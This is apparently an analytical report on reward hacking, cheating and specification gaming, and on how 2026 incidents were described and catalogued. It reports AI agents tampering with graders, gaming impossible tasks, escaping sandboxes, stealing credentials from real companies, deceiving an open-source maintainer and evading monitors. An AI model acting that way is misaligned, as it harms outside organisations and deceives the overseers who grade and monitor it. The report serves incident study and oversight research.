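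The definition leaves out intention and awareness, so it doesn't matter whether the hard-coding agent "knew" that the user would object or had picked up a habit from its training data. The definition also doesn't apply to a single run, because J is an average. An honest converter might pass all ten tests and still be worthless to the user if every test date happened to fall in a century the user didn't care about. Its scores would be the same as those from hard-coding. Investigators often have only one run, so they need the transcript as well as the scores.

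*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, offers an alternative definition that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, as average speed correlates with shorter commutes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimises the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 definition.

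The two definitions can disagree about the calendar program. Suppose an agent writes a partly working converter and hard-codes the rest, so that it passes all ten tests and is worth 5. Comparing this policy with the honest one shows that the tests are hackable. But if the base policy is an old program worth 3, the user is better off than before, and under the 2024 definition the agent has not hacked anything. That conclusion is closer to how most users would judge the result, although somebody still has to choose the base policy.

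### Tampering, cheating and badly written tasks

An agent could also get ten out of ten by editing the file that stores the score, which is called reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Everitt and colleagues, limits the term to inappropriate influence on the reward process itself and excludes gaming a reward function. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise every kind of tampering.

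The distinction is still worth keeping for incident reports. If a model hard-codes the answers, the statement "the program passed ten tests" is true but misleading. Tampering may make the statement false, and other scores from the same system can't be trusted until someone has checked that system. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes models that tried to inject malicious code into the software that graded them and to alter their own message logs. OpenAI found that none of the observed attempts to manipulate their tool-use records changed the logs its graders and monitors saw. "Attempted tampering" would be an accurate name for this behavior.

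Cheating on an evaluation differs from reward hacking because an evaluation normally measures a model without training it, so there is no reward to hack. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines such cheating as exploiting a gap between what a test should measure and how it works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement. The post divides it into solution contamination, such as finding the answers online, and grader gaming, such as disabling the checks that a program has to pass. In one of the centre's cybersecurity tests, which was supposed to measure whether agents could exploit a particular flaw, agents instead crashed a server by flooding it with requests. At least 4.8% of the logs for that test contained a success that depended on cheating, compared with well under 1% for each of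 two public benchmarks.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden in order to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes attempted this. But AISI counted attempts and the American centre counted successes, so their cheating rates can't be compared, even though both bodies use the same word and a similar definition.

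A test result can also depend on how evaluators count cheating. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

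Sometimes an agent misses the user's intention because the task was badly written. If a user asks for dates in "the old calendar" and means the Hebrew one, an agent that converts them to the Julian calendar has made a reasonable choice. Read literally, the definition from Krakovna and colleagues seems too broad, since it might count this as specification gaming because the agent followed the words but missed the intention. An investigator could ask whether a competent person with the same instructions would have done the same thing. If so, "badly written task" is the fairer description.

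Bad tasks and gaming often occur together, because an agent that can't complete a task honestly can pass only by cheating. Evaluators use such tasks to test for gaming. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on its Mythos Preview model, the model cheated on 37.5% of the impossible coding problems the company gave it, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to cheat.

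OpenAI describes a harder case from training. An agent had to publish a post whose update time showed a particular date, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It followed the instruction exactly and received a positive reward. The task was defective, and the agent's method was well outside what anyone had meant to allow, so a report should mention both.

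### Three rival usages

The Alignment Forum's entry *reward hacking* describes reward hacking as "also known as specification gaming". *What is reward hacking?*, an introductory explainer, treats reward hacking as the special case of specification gaming that occurs in systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the objective is a reward function. By that definition, the evolved radio circuit that the 2016 paper used to illustrate reward hacking is an example only of specification gaming.

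*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the important division is between training and use. It uses "misspecified-reward exploitation" for behaviour that scores well on a training reward in ways the developer did not want, and "task gaming" for cheating on a task described in the model's prompt.

Reward hacking and specification gaming can each occur without the other. If people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings can make a model flatter its users, which exploits the reward without cheating on any task. Conversely, the essay cites research in which models began to game tasks after training on documents about reward hacking, although no faulty reward reinforced the behaviour. The difference affects the remedy, because repairing training tasks that reward cheating will not be enough if the cheating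 has another source.

In one post, METR called cheating on its tests "reward hacking", but acknowledged in a footnote that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. METR took the cheating as evidence of what the models had learned in training. After a reader quoted the footnote in a comment under *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, the essay's author replied that METR's explanation was plausible but that its results did not fully establish it. In its later June 2026 evaluation, METR used the word "cheating" and defined it.

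Developers still use "reward hacking" for both concepts. Anthropic's definition, as quoted in *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training*, begins with a model that technically satisfies the rules while violating a task's intent, which is specification gaming, and ends with a loophole "to maximize reward". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, lists reward hacking among the kinds of misbehaviour a monitor flagged in simulated everyday coding work, although the model was not being trained on those tasks. The card also introduces "oversight gaming" for a model that reasons about how it is being graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI previously called this "undermining evaluation validity".

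Under the strict sense of reward hacking, two agents could produce identical transcripts in the same test environment and only one would be reward hacking, because only its developer later used the score for training. Someone who has just the transcript can't tell which. "Specification gaming" avoids this problem, but it fits badly when the prompt explicitly forbids the shortcut, because the agent is then breaking its written instructions and gaming only the scoring rule.

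"Cheating" is probably the best everyday word for an outside evaluator, who can see that an agent broke the rules of a test but usually can't see how the developer trained it. But the word suggests dishonesty. AISI says it uses the word without implying deceptive intent, and this caution seems right. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thought some may have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

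### A possible cause is not the event

AISI gave a model a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. "Cheating" gives a likely reason for what the model did, and "attempted unauthorised access" describes the act itself. Both are accurate, but a report that used only "cheating" would leave out the attempted access, which a security team needs to know about.

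OpenAI describes the July break-in at Hugging Face in both ways. Its technical report discusses the models' search for test answers under "reward hacking", while its public summary states that the models "circumvented controls" and "compromised" systems at both companies. Hugging Face could establish from its own records that someone had broken in, but only OpenAI had the evidence about training needed to determine whether reward hacking in the strict sense was a cause.

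OpenAI did find such evidence. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the setup to reach the hidden program, copied the answer, and received a reward. OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. This is good evidence that training made the behaviour more likely, but it can't be the whole explanation, because training can only reinforce something a model has already done. OpenAI also blames impossible test questions, the models' persistence, and the messages they sent one another.

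People who agree that the agents were cheating can still disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions online, which Hamin and Edelman would call solution contamination. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, which found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". That would be closer to what Hamin and Edelman call grader gaming. The event would still be described as unauthorised access whichever account is right.

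The same kind of event can also have a different cause. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without the user's permission, the model took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the model was trying to raise a score, and it may just have been careless about what a debugging request allowed. If a criminal had told an agent to take the token, that too would have been unauthorised access, but the agent would have been doing what its user wanted.

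The term "reward hacking" covers both a break-in at another company and a program that prints ten memorised dates, and on its own it doesn't indicate who was harmed. A reporter can give the event, the company affected and the suspected cause in one sentence: "Models under test gained unauthorised access to another company's servers, and the developer believes that training had rewarded similar cheating."

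## How did laboratories, safety institutes and the press describe the incidents of 2026?

AI agents under test reached outside systems in three ways in 2026. Some got past a barrier, some used an internet connection that people had left open by mistake, and some had permission to be online. Headline writers often used the same few words for all three. The organisations that disclosed the incidents described more carefully how the agents got out, but in several of their first accounts they played down what the agents did next.

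### April: an escape on request

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a long safety report, for its Mythos Preview model. The card describes an incident with an earlier version that the company had been using internally. A simulated user told the model to try to get out of a locked-down computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model reached the open internet and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

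Anthropic described the incident as "leaking information as part of a requested sandbox escape", which distinguishes the leak from the escape the model had been asked to attempt. Anthropic added in a footnote that the model's weights were on a different system, so the test had not shown the model "fully escaping containment".

Few of the headlines kept the word "requested". Landymore's *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing* explained that a simulated user had instructed the model to attempt the escape, but its headline applies "reckless" to the escape. Anthropic used that word for ignoring common-sense or explicit limits, which fits the model's public posts better than an escape it was told to attempt. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported that the model had gone online "without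 authorisation", then that testers had instructed it to attempt an escape. An article on the Chinese portal NetEase went further, saying of the escape and the email, "No one told it to do this", a statement that is true of the public posts instead.

Specialists could also be unclear on this point. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gave the escape as an example of "reckless, deceptive, and unauthorized actions".

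The system card also reports escapes that nobody requested. During training, the model sometimes got past network restrictions and downloaded data that let it skip the work. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic noted that the technique matched the one in the requested escape, but called these cases "a form of reward hacking". They were also escapes, because the model's own commands got past a working barrier. None of these headlines mentions an unrequested escape, although that is surely the more worrying kind.

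### July: OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, gave the first public account of it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an "intrusion" by an "attacker" using an autonomous agent system. The company did not yet know whose system it was, and wondered whether the attacker had used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". Both guesses assumed a hostile operator, but OpenAI was running the models itself, with reduced safeguards, as a test. The headline of Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) remained accurate after this came out because it did not specify who had launched the agent.

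OpenAI published a full account in August. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. Of the 898 questions, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the questions that agents discussed on their improvised message board. From 8 July, agents got past the controls that kept them off the internet and searched for answers. OpenAI reports that between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

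OpenAI's first post, on 21 July, was titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title contains nothing false, but it presents the two companies as partners in a repair, when OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. "During model evaluation" also suggests that the event stayed inside a test. In the body of the post, which was much franker, OpenAI said that its models had used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers, so "security incident" understates the event mainly for people who read only the title.

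The body of OpenAI's July post probably led readers to imagine a quicker response than the company made. OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but the alert that led to this discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly announced the intrusion. The technical report also describes an earlier alert, on 27 June, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

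OpenAI also wrote in that post that the models had combined flaws "to obtain test solutions" from Hugging Face's production database, which could mean that they got the solutions or only that they tried to. In an interview broadcast by the public radio station WUWM (2026), a reporter said that Hugging Face had caught the models before they could get the "cheat sheet". In August, OpenAI reported that some agents had in fact copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, although the whole effort did not improve their scores.

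Several of OpenAI's descriptions changed within weeks. On 21 July the company called one of the models "pre-release", which suggests a product on its way to customers. On 28 July it said that this model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. It added that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. By August OpenAI was also describing how an agent had taken control of a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform.

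OpenAI also changed how it classified the event. It first called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Three days later, a spokesperson dropped the word "cyber", telling Fortune (2026) that it was "an unprecedented incident" and "an important moment for AI safety". On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The emphasis had moved from the flaws that the models exploited to why they were exploiting them. OpenAI had learned more by then, so the change does not necessarily mean that it had been hiding anything in July.

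Later disclosures also cast doubt on "unprecedented". On 29 July, Fortune (2026) called the OpenAI event the "first significant autonomous AI hack", but Anthropic has since disclosed that its own models broke into real organisations' systems in January and April. The OpenAI event may still be the first on that scale, but nobody could know in July whether it was the first of its kind, so "first disclosed" would have been safer.

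OpenAI avoided the word "escape" in its first post, and in the technical report it wrote of agents that "circumvented controls" and moved "beyond their sandbox environment". Anthropic, however, wrote that OpenAI's models had "escaped an isolated test environment", and ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, also used the word. The word was accurate, since the agents had got past a working barrier. But ThaiCERT also made the larger claim that a model had "escaped control", although OpenAI was able to stop the runs once it understood what was happening.

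The German broadcaster DW repeated "went rogue" in its opening sentence, but Fatimah then immediately quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who referred to "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". The reporter on WUWM used "rogue" more carefully, saying that OpenAI's models "did kind of go rogue", whereas a Meta model had internet access because of somebody's error. Even so, the word can mislead. Fortune (2026) objected in August that if people think of agents as autonomous, they overlook the responsibility of the humans who build them.

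### 30 July: Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet, and reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the test environments.

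In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked the company's systems. The model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In each of four runs, it recognised at some point that the system was real, but this didn't make it stop.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

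Anthropic wrote that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself or deliberately attempt to escape its test environment" in any of the incidents. "Exfiltrate itself" refers to the model's weights. But data did leave the victims' systems, and elsewhere in the same post Anthropic used "exfiltrate" for the security company's credentials. A hurried reader could easily take the denial to mean that nothing had been stolen.

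The second half of the denial is accurate because there was no barrier to get past. Anthropic added in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that the models had no need to "hack out" of anything. However, the denial only describes what happened in the incidents and is not evidence of what a model would do if there were a barrier. When Anthropic later tested Mythos 5 on simulated coding tasks that the model could not complete without crossing a sandbox boundary, it tried to cross in 59% of runs.

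Some reports used other words for the Anthropic incidents. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's models "escaped" and that Anthropic's "hacked three organizations". The change of verb keeps the distinction, at least for readers who notice it. Infosecurity Magazine wrote of access to a third party's system "without authorization", which is plain but correct. Paganini's (2026) headline, *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, is better than either "escape" or "misconfiguration" alone, because "sandbox failure" places the first fault in the test environment and the rest of the headline also faults the model's behaviour.

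### 4 August: the UK institute's granted access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately let its agents use the internet. It ran 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge across seven models, with the developers' filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of those attempts. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

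In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found that some of the 19 actions had limited real-world effects but identified no resulting harm.

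AISI used the term "unsanctioned agent behaviour" and denied an escape even more plainly than Anthropic had, saying "this was not a case of a model escaping its secure test environment". It added that no agent had tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

Some journalists reported the denial. CyberScoop quoted it, but introduced it as the "one critical way" in which AISI's incident differed from those at OpenAI and Anthropic. This implies that Anthropic's models had escaped, which Anthropic had denied five days earlier. The actual difference between the two cases is that AISI had decided to allow internet access and Anthropic had not. Scientific American focused on the fake identities and the pressure on the maintainer. That was probably the best choice, because AISI considered the deception new and had treated internet access as routine.

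Other coverage used the language of escape. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists, among its reports on the AISI case, The Washington Post's article about models "breaking out of their cages" and another about "rogue AI incidents". The Post's headline suits the OpenAI event but not AISI's, where internet access was not restricted. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) grouped the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents as cases in which a model "broke through the boundaries it was meant to stay within". That is true of all three if "boundaries" means the intended scope of a task, but "broke through" will make most readers think the model got past a physical or technical barrier.

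A Reuters headline in the same database entry refers to "new security breaches", although the attack on the open-source project failed. Willison instead wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", making the institute, rather than the model, the subject of the sentence. This wording is a useful corrective to "rogue", but it is also incomplete, since AISI had neither planned nor foreseen what the agents did.

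AISI's own wording holds up fairly well. "Unsanctioned" is defensible even though nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because an action can fall outside what an operator meant to allow even if the operator never forbade it. AISI admits that it had not thought an instruction against deception necessary. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its scope. AISI reported this openly and pointed out that agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

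"Controlled evaluation" is harder to defend, because AISI controlled access to its own computers but not, for three days, what its agents did to other people. AISI used the phrase to reassure people that the incident had not happened in ordinary use. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. The agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and nobody noticed them until general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July.

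The organisations also counted incidents differently. AISI counted its 19 actions in 10 runs as one incident, while Anthropic counted six runs as three incidents, one for each exercise. Neither method is wrong, but readers cannot tell from these counts which organisation had the bigger problem.

### 5 August: Meta

Meta confirmed a similar event the day after AISI's disclosure. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said one of its models had gained internet access because of a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had also built Anthropic's test environments. The model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". An Irregular spokesperson called this the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed and denied that it involved a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

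Citing people familiar with the matter, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta's statement left this out. The phrase "exploited a vulnerability" could describe anything from viewing a page to causing serious damage. WUWM's reporter noted that Meta would not give further details of what its model had done.

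Newspapers carrying Reuters reports chose different headlines. The Star's mentions only the hack, while Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) mentions both the hack and the misconfiguration in eight words, so a headline can be short without omitting either.

Meta also said that the event was "similar" to earlier ones at other companies. CNN, quoted in Willison (2026), took this to mean the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison with Anthropic is sound, but OpenAI's models got out by exploiting an unknown flaw, not through a connection someone had left open.

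The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also merged the incidents in a letter to Meta, writing that in each scenario the models "gained internet access" and acted "without specific tasking direction". Meta's model already had internet access and did not have to gain it as OpenAI's did. Nobody had told any of these models to attack a real company, but the models in the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic had been told to hack something.

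### The events side by side

| Event | How agents reached the internet | Did anyone tell them to do it? | Outside systems reached | Harm | Discloser's label | Press label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Barrier crossed | Yes, apart from the public posts | Public websites | Details of the exploit became public | "Requested sandbox escape" | "Escaped a sandbox" |
| OpenAI, July | Barrier crossed | Told to exploit test software, but not to leave the test or attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face's live servers; accounts on four other services | Loss of credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories | "Security incident during model evaluation"; later "misaligned" | "Went rogue and hacked startup" |
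| Anthropic, 30 July | Path left open | Told to attack fictional companies, not real ones | Three organisations' systems; 14 more systems ran the malicious package | Loss of credentials and user data; deleted records | "Operational failure"; later "misaligned" | "Hacked three organizations"; "sandbox failure" |
| AISI, 4 August | Access granted | Told to solve a challenge, but not to deceive people or attack real projects | GitHub and a file-transfer service | None identified, beyond limited effects | "Unsanctioned agent behaviour" | "New security breaches"; "rogue" |
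| Meta, 5 August | Path left open | Meta has not published the instructions | One unnamed company | Changes to internal systems, according to Mann's sources | "Misconfiguration" | "Hacks another company" |

### What "misconfiguration" leaves out

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model that lets it act. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been following their instructions and had attacked real companies because they mistakenly believed those companies were part of the exercise. Anthropic criticised Mythos 5 for the lengths it went to in publishing its package, but presented the incidents mainly as a mistake in setting up a test.

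On 31 August Anthropic named two "alignment issues" in addition to the operational failure. The first was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence so as to keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic still used "may" when describing the first issue, but TechSpot wrote without a hedge that a model "rationalized evidence".

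By 9 September Anthropic had also dropped most of its hedging. In its alignment assessment, Anthropic (2026) called the models' actions misaligned and withdrew part of its July explanation, conceding that it had treated the model's own statements as sufficient evidence of what the model believed. Anthropic still considered the configuration error the immediate cause, but wrote that it had "exposed a second failure" in the models' behaviour.

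The best evidence for the change concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed each piece of output that the model had received during the incident, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. The model was therefore capable of recognising such signs, but during the incident it had clearly done so in about 1% of its actions.

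The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and edited the evidence to make the target look more real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, regardless of which evidence it saw. If a false belief that the target wasn't real had been driving these actions, weakening that belief should have made them less frequent. The model abandoned its original route when a line of output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

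A comparison between models also suggests that "misconfiguration" is not a full explanation. When Anthropic put other models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 held back every time, whereas Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays. All of them faced the same open connection, so the connection can't explain the difference. Opus 5 did worse than the original model in a replay of the third incident, which is a reason not to rank the models on this evidence, but it doesn't show that misconfiguration fully explains what happened.

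In its July post, Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped when it realised that its target was real. In September, the company reported that when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The researchers concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky.

Anthropic's September account also described worse harm. In July the company had reported that Opus 4.7 took credentials and gained access to a database. In September it added that the model had downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

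Still, the July explanation had some basis. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real but assumed it had permission to attack, and none of the prompts had specified which systems were off limits. In unchanged replays, it acted against the real company's systems about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Clearer instructions might well have prevented that incident. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the command to do so didn't work. "Operational failure" fits this incident better than the others, and Anthropic considers it the least worrying of the four.

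Anthropic's later wording also calls for some caution. "Biased reasoning" is a claim about how a model reached its conclusions, and the company admits that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and that it relied heavily on other models to grade the results. "Recklessness" is easier to check, because anyone with the transcript can see that Mythos 5 continued for hundreds of actions, looking for a phone number, an email address and money.

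An agent's description of its situation can end up in a public statement, as happened with the word "simulation." The prompt told Mythos 5 that its environment was simulated, the model repeated this throughout its written reasoning, and Anthropic relied on that reasoning in July. One of the company's automated monitors made the same mistake. In a later trial, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results. An investigator writing a first report would do better to start from the actions and attribute any claim about the model's beliefs to the model's own text.

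OpenAI and Anthropic each took five or six weeks to go from a security or operational label to "misaligned". Meta still publicly describes its incident as a "misconfiguration". A misconfiguration probably explains how Meta's model got online, because the model was in the same kind of test environment as Anthropic's. But the label doesn't indicate whether the model ignored signs that its target was real, as Mythos 5 did. Outsiders would need the transcript to find out.

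## How do incident trackers define and classify what they record?

An editor adds an event to an incident tracker after deciding that it meets the tracker's definition, and then labels it. The main trackers use different definitions, and most of their labels describe the harm an event did or its technical cause. If an agent escapes a sandbox and hurts nobody, one tracker could therefore record the escape as a hazard while another omits it, and few of the labels would help a researcher find it.

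### Incident, hazard, issue and variant

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, classifies AI events by whether they have caused harm. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. Incidents and hazards can each be classed as "serious", and the most severe category is the "AI disaster", which disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

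*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. An event can therefore qualify even if no harm happened. The word "alleged" matters because the editors work from public reports and do not rule on whether each claim is true. A system is implicated if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it, even if the system was not the main cause.

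At first the database's only category was "incident". By 2022 its editors had a backlog of reports that described a danger but no harmful event. At least nine of them concerned facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, and the editors were waiting for a known case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a second category, the "issue", for alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". One example is a study showing that small changes to a stop sign can fool image-recognition software. They did not call it an incident because nobody had exploited the weakness. They also hoped that a category below "incident" would encourage companies to disclose problems before arguing about how to classify them.

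The same paper introduced the "variant", an incident that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. Editors can file variants under the original incident. This helps because a popular chatbot can do the same kind of harm thousands of times, and editors could not research every case. Anthropic's break-ins would probably not be variants of one another because a different model was responsible each time, even though the test environments had the same fault.

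AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) requires an incident to become public, which the other trackers do not. Its definition, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, describes an incident as a "sudden" event that "becomes public", amounts to some kind of crisis, loss or disruption, and either causes harm or has the potential to. Read literally, the definition would mean that the break-in by an Anthropic model in January 2026 could not have been an incident until the company disclosed it in September, whatever harm it had done. "Sudden" would also exclude harm that builds up slowly.

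People also disagree about how closely AI must be involved. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects to several AIAAIC entries, including one on smog from gas turbines at a data centre run by the AI company xAI and one on a copyright lawsuit over training data. The paper argues that no AI application caused the smog and that the lawsuit may not fit the OECD's definition. The objection to the lawsuit is weak, because Perset and Aranda include harm from developing a system and give copyright infringement during training as an example. Even the smog might qualify as indirect environmental harm from development. Atherton and McGregor would probably exclude it, because they don't consider an AI company's involvement sufficient. Both entries may belong in AIAAIC anyway, because it also collects controversies.

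### Where a near miss goes

The malicious code that one of the UK AI Security Institute's agents submitted to an open-source project, and that the maintainer rejected, provides a test case. Assuming that the agent's pressure on the maintainer did no harm in itself, the trackers' written rules would lead to these results:

| Tracker | Does it require actual harm? | Likely label for the rejected code |
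|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | For an incident, but not for a hazard | AI hazard |
| AI Incident Database | No, near harm is enough | AI incident |
| AIAAIC | No, potential harm is enough | AI incident, if the attempt counts as a disruption or crisis |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | It takes its records from the AI Incident Database | AI incident, with additional labels |

For the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't, because the safeguard is part of the system. So if the agent's own filter had blocked the malicious code before the maintainer saw it, the attempt would probably not have been an incident, but it could still have been an OECD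 hazard.

This rule stops the database from filling up with every request a filter blocks. It also excludes cases where only one filter stopped an agent from harming a real victim, and those cases are useful evidence of how much developers depend on their filters.

By default, Atherton and McGregor also exclude errors that "remain inside testing" and demonstrations of a weakness that cause no harm or credible near harm outside the test. This rule would probably exclude Mythos Preview's escape in April, which it had been asked to attempt, although the case is arguable because it also posted on public websites without being asked. The OECD could treat the same escape as a hazard, since its definition has no exception for tests.

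In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) planned to reduce these differences. They expected "hazard" to become the dominant term and said they would harmonise the database's "issues" with it. The October 2026 guide still uses "issue". Changing the name would not be enough, because the two organisations would still disagree about near misses.

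The OECD's monitor uses language models to apply the definitions. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event. A small model discards clusters that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If the models label two of three articles as hazards, the event becomes a hazard, even if they had first called it an incident. The label for the rejected code could therefore depend on whether most articles described an attempt or, like one Reuters headline, "security breaches".

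### Sorting by harm, cause and risk

Once an event is in a database, annotators can classify it under a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its founder assumed that reasonable people would classify the same incident differently. The taxonomies are easiest to compare when applied to the same event, such as one from July 2025, when a coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything.

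The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed its taxonomy around harm. An annotator decides whether the harm was tangible, meaning an observable injury, loss or damage, or intangible, which often depends on social norms. The annotator also separates actual harm from near misses and issues. Deleting the database was a tangible harm because data was lost. The version in the AI Incident Database has 70 fields, including the sector, the location and the people involved. However, an annotator could describe the loss in detail without explaining why the agent ignored its instructions.

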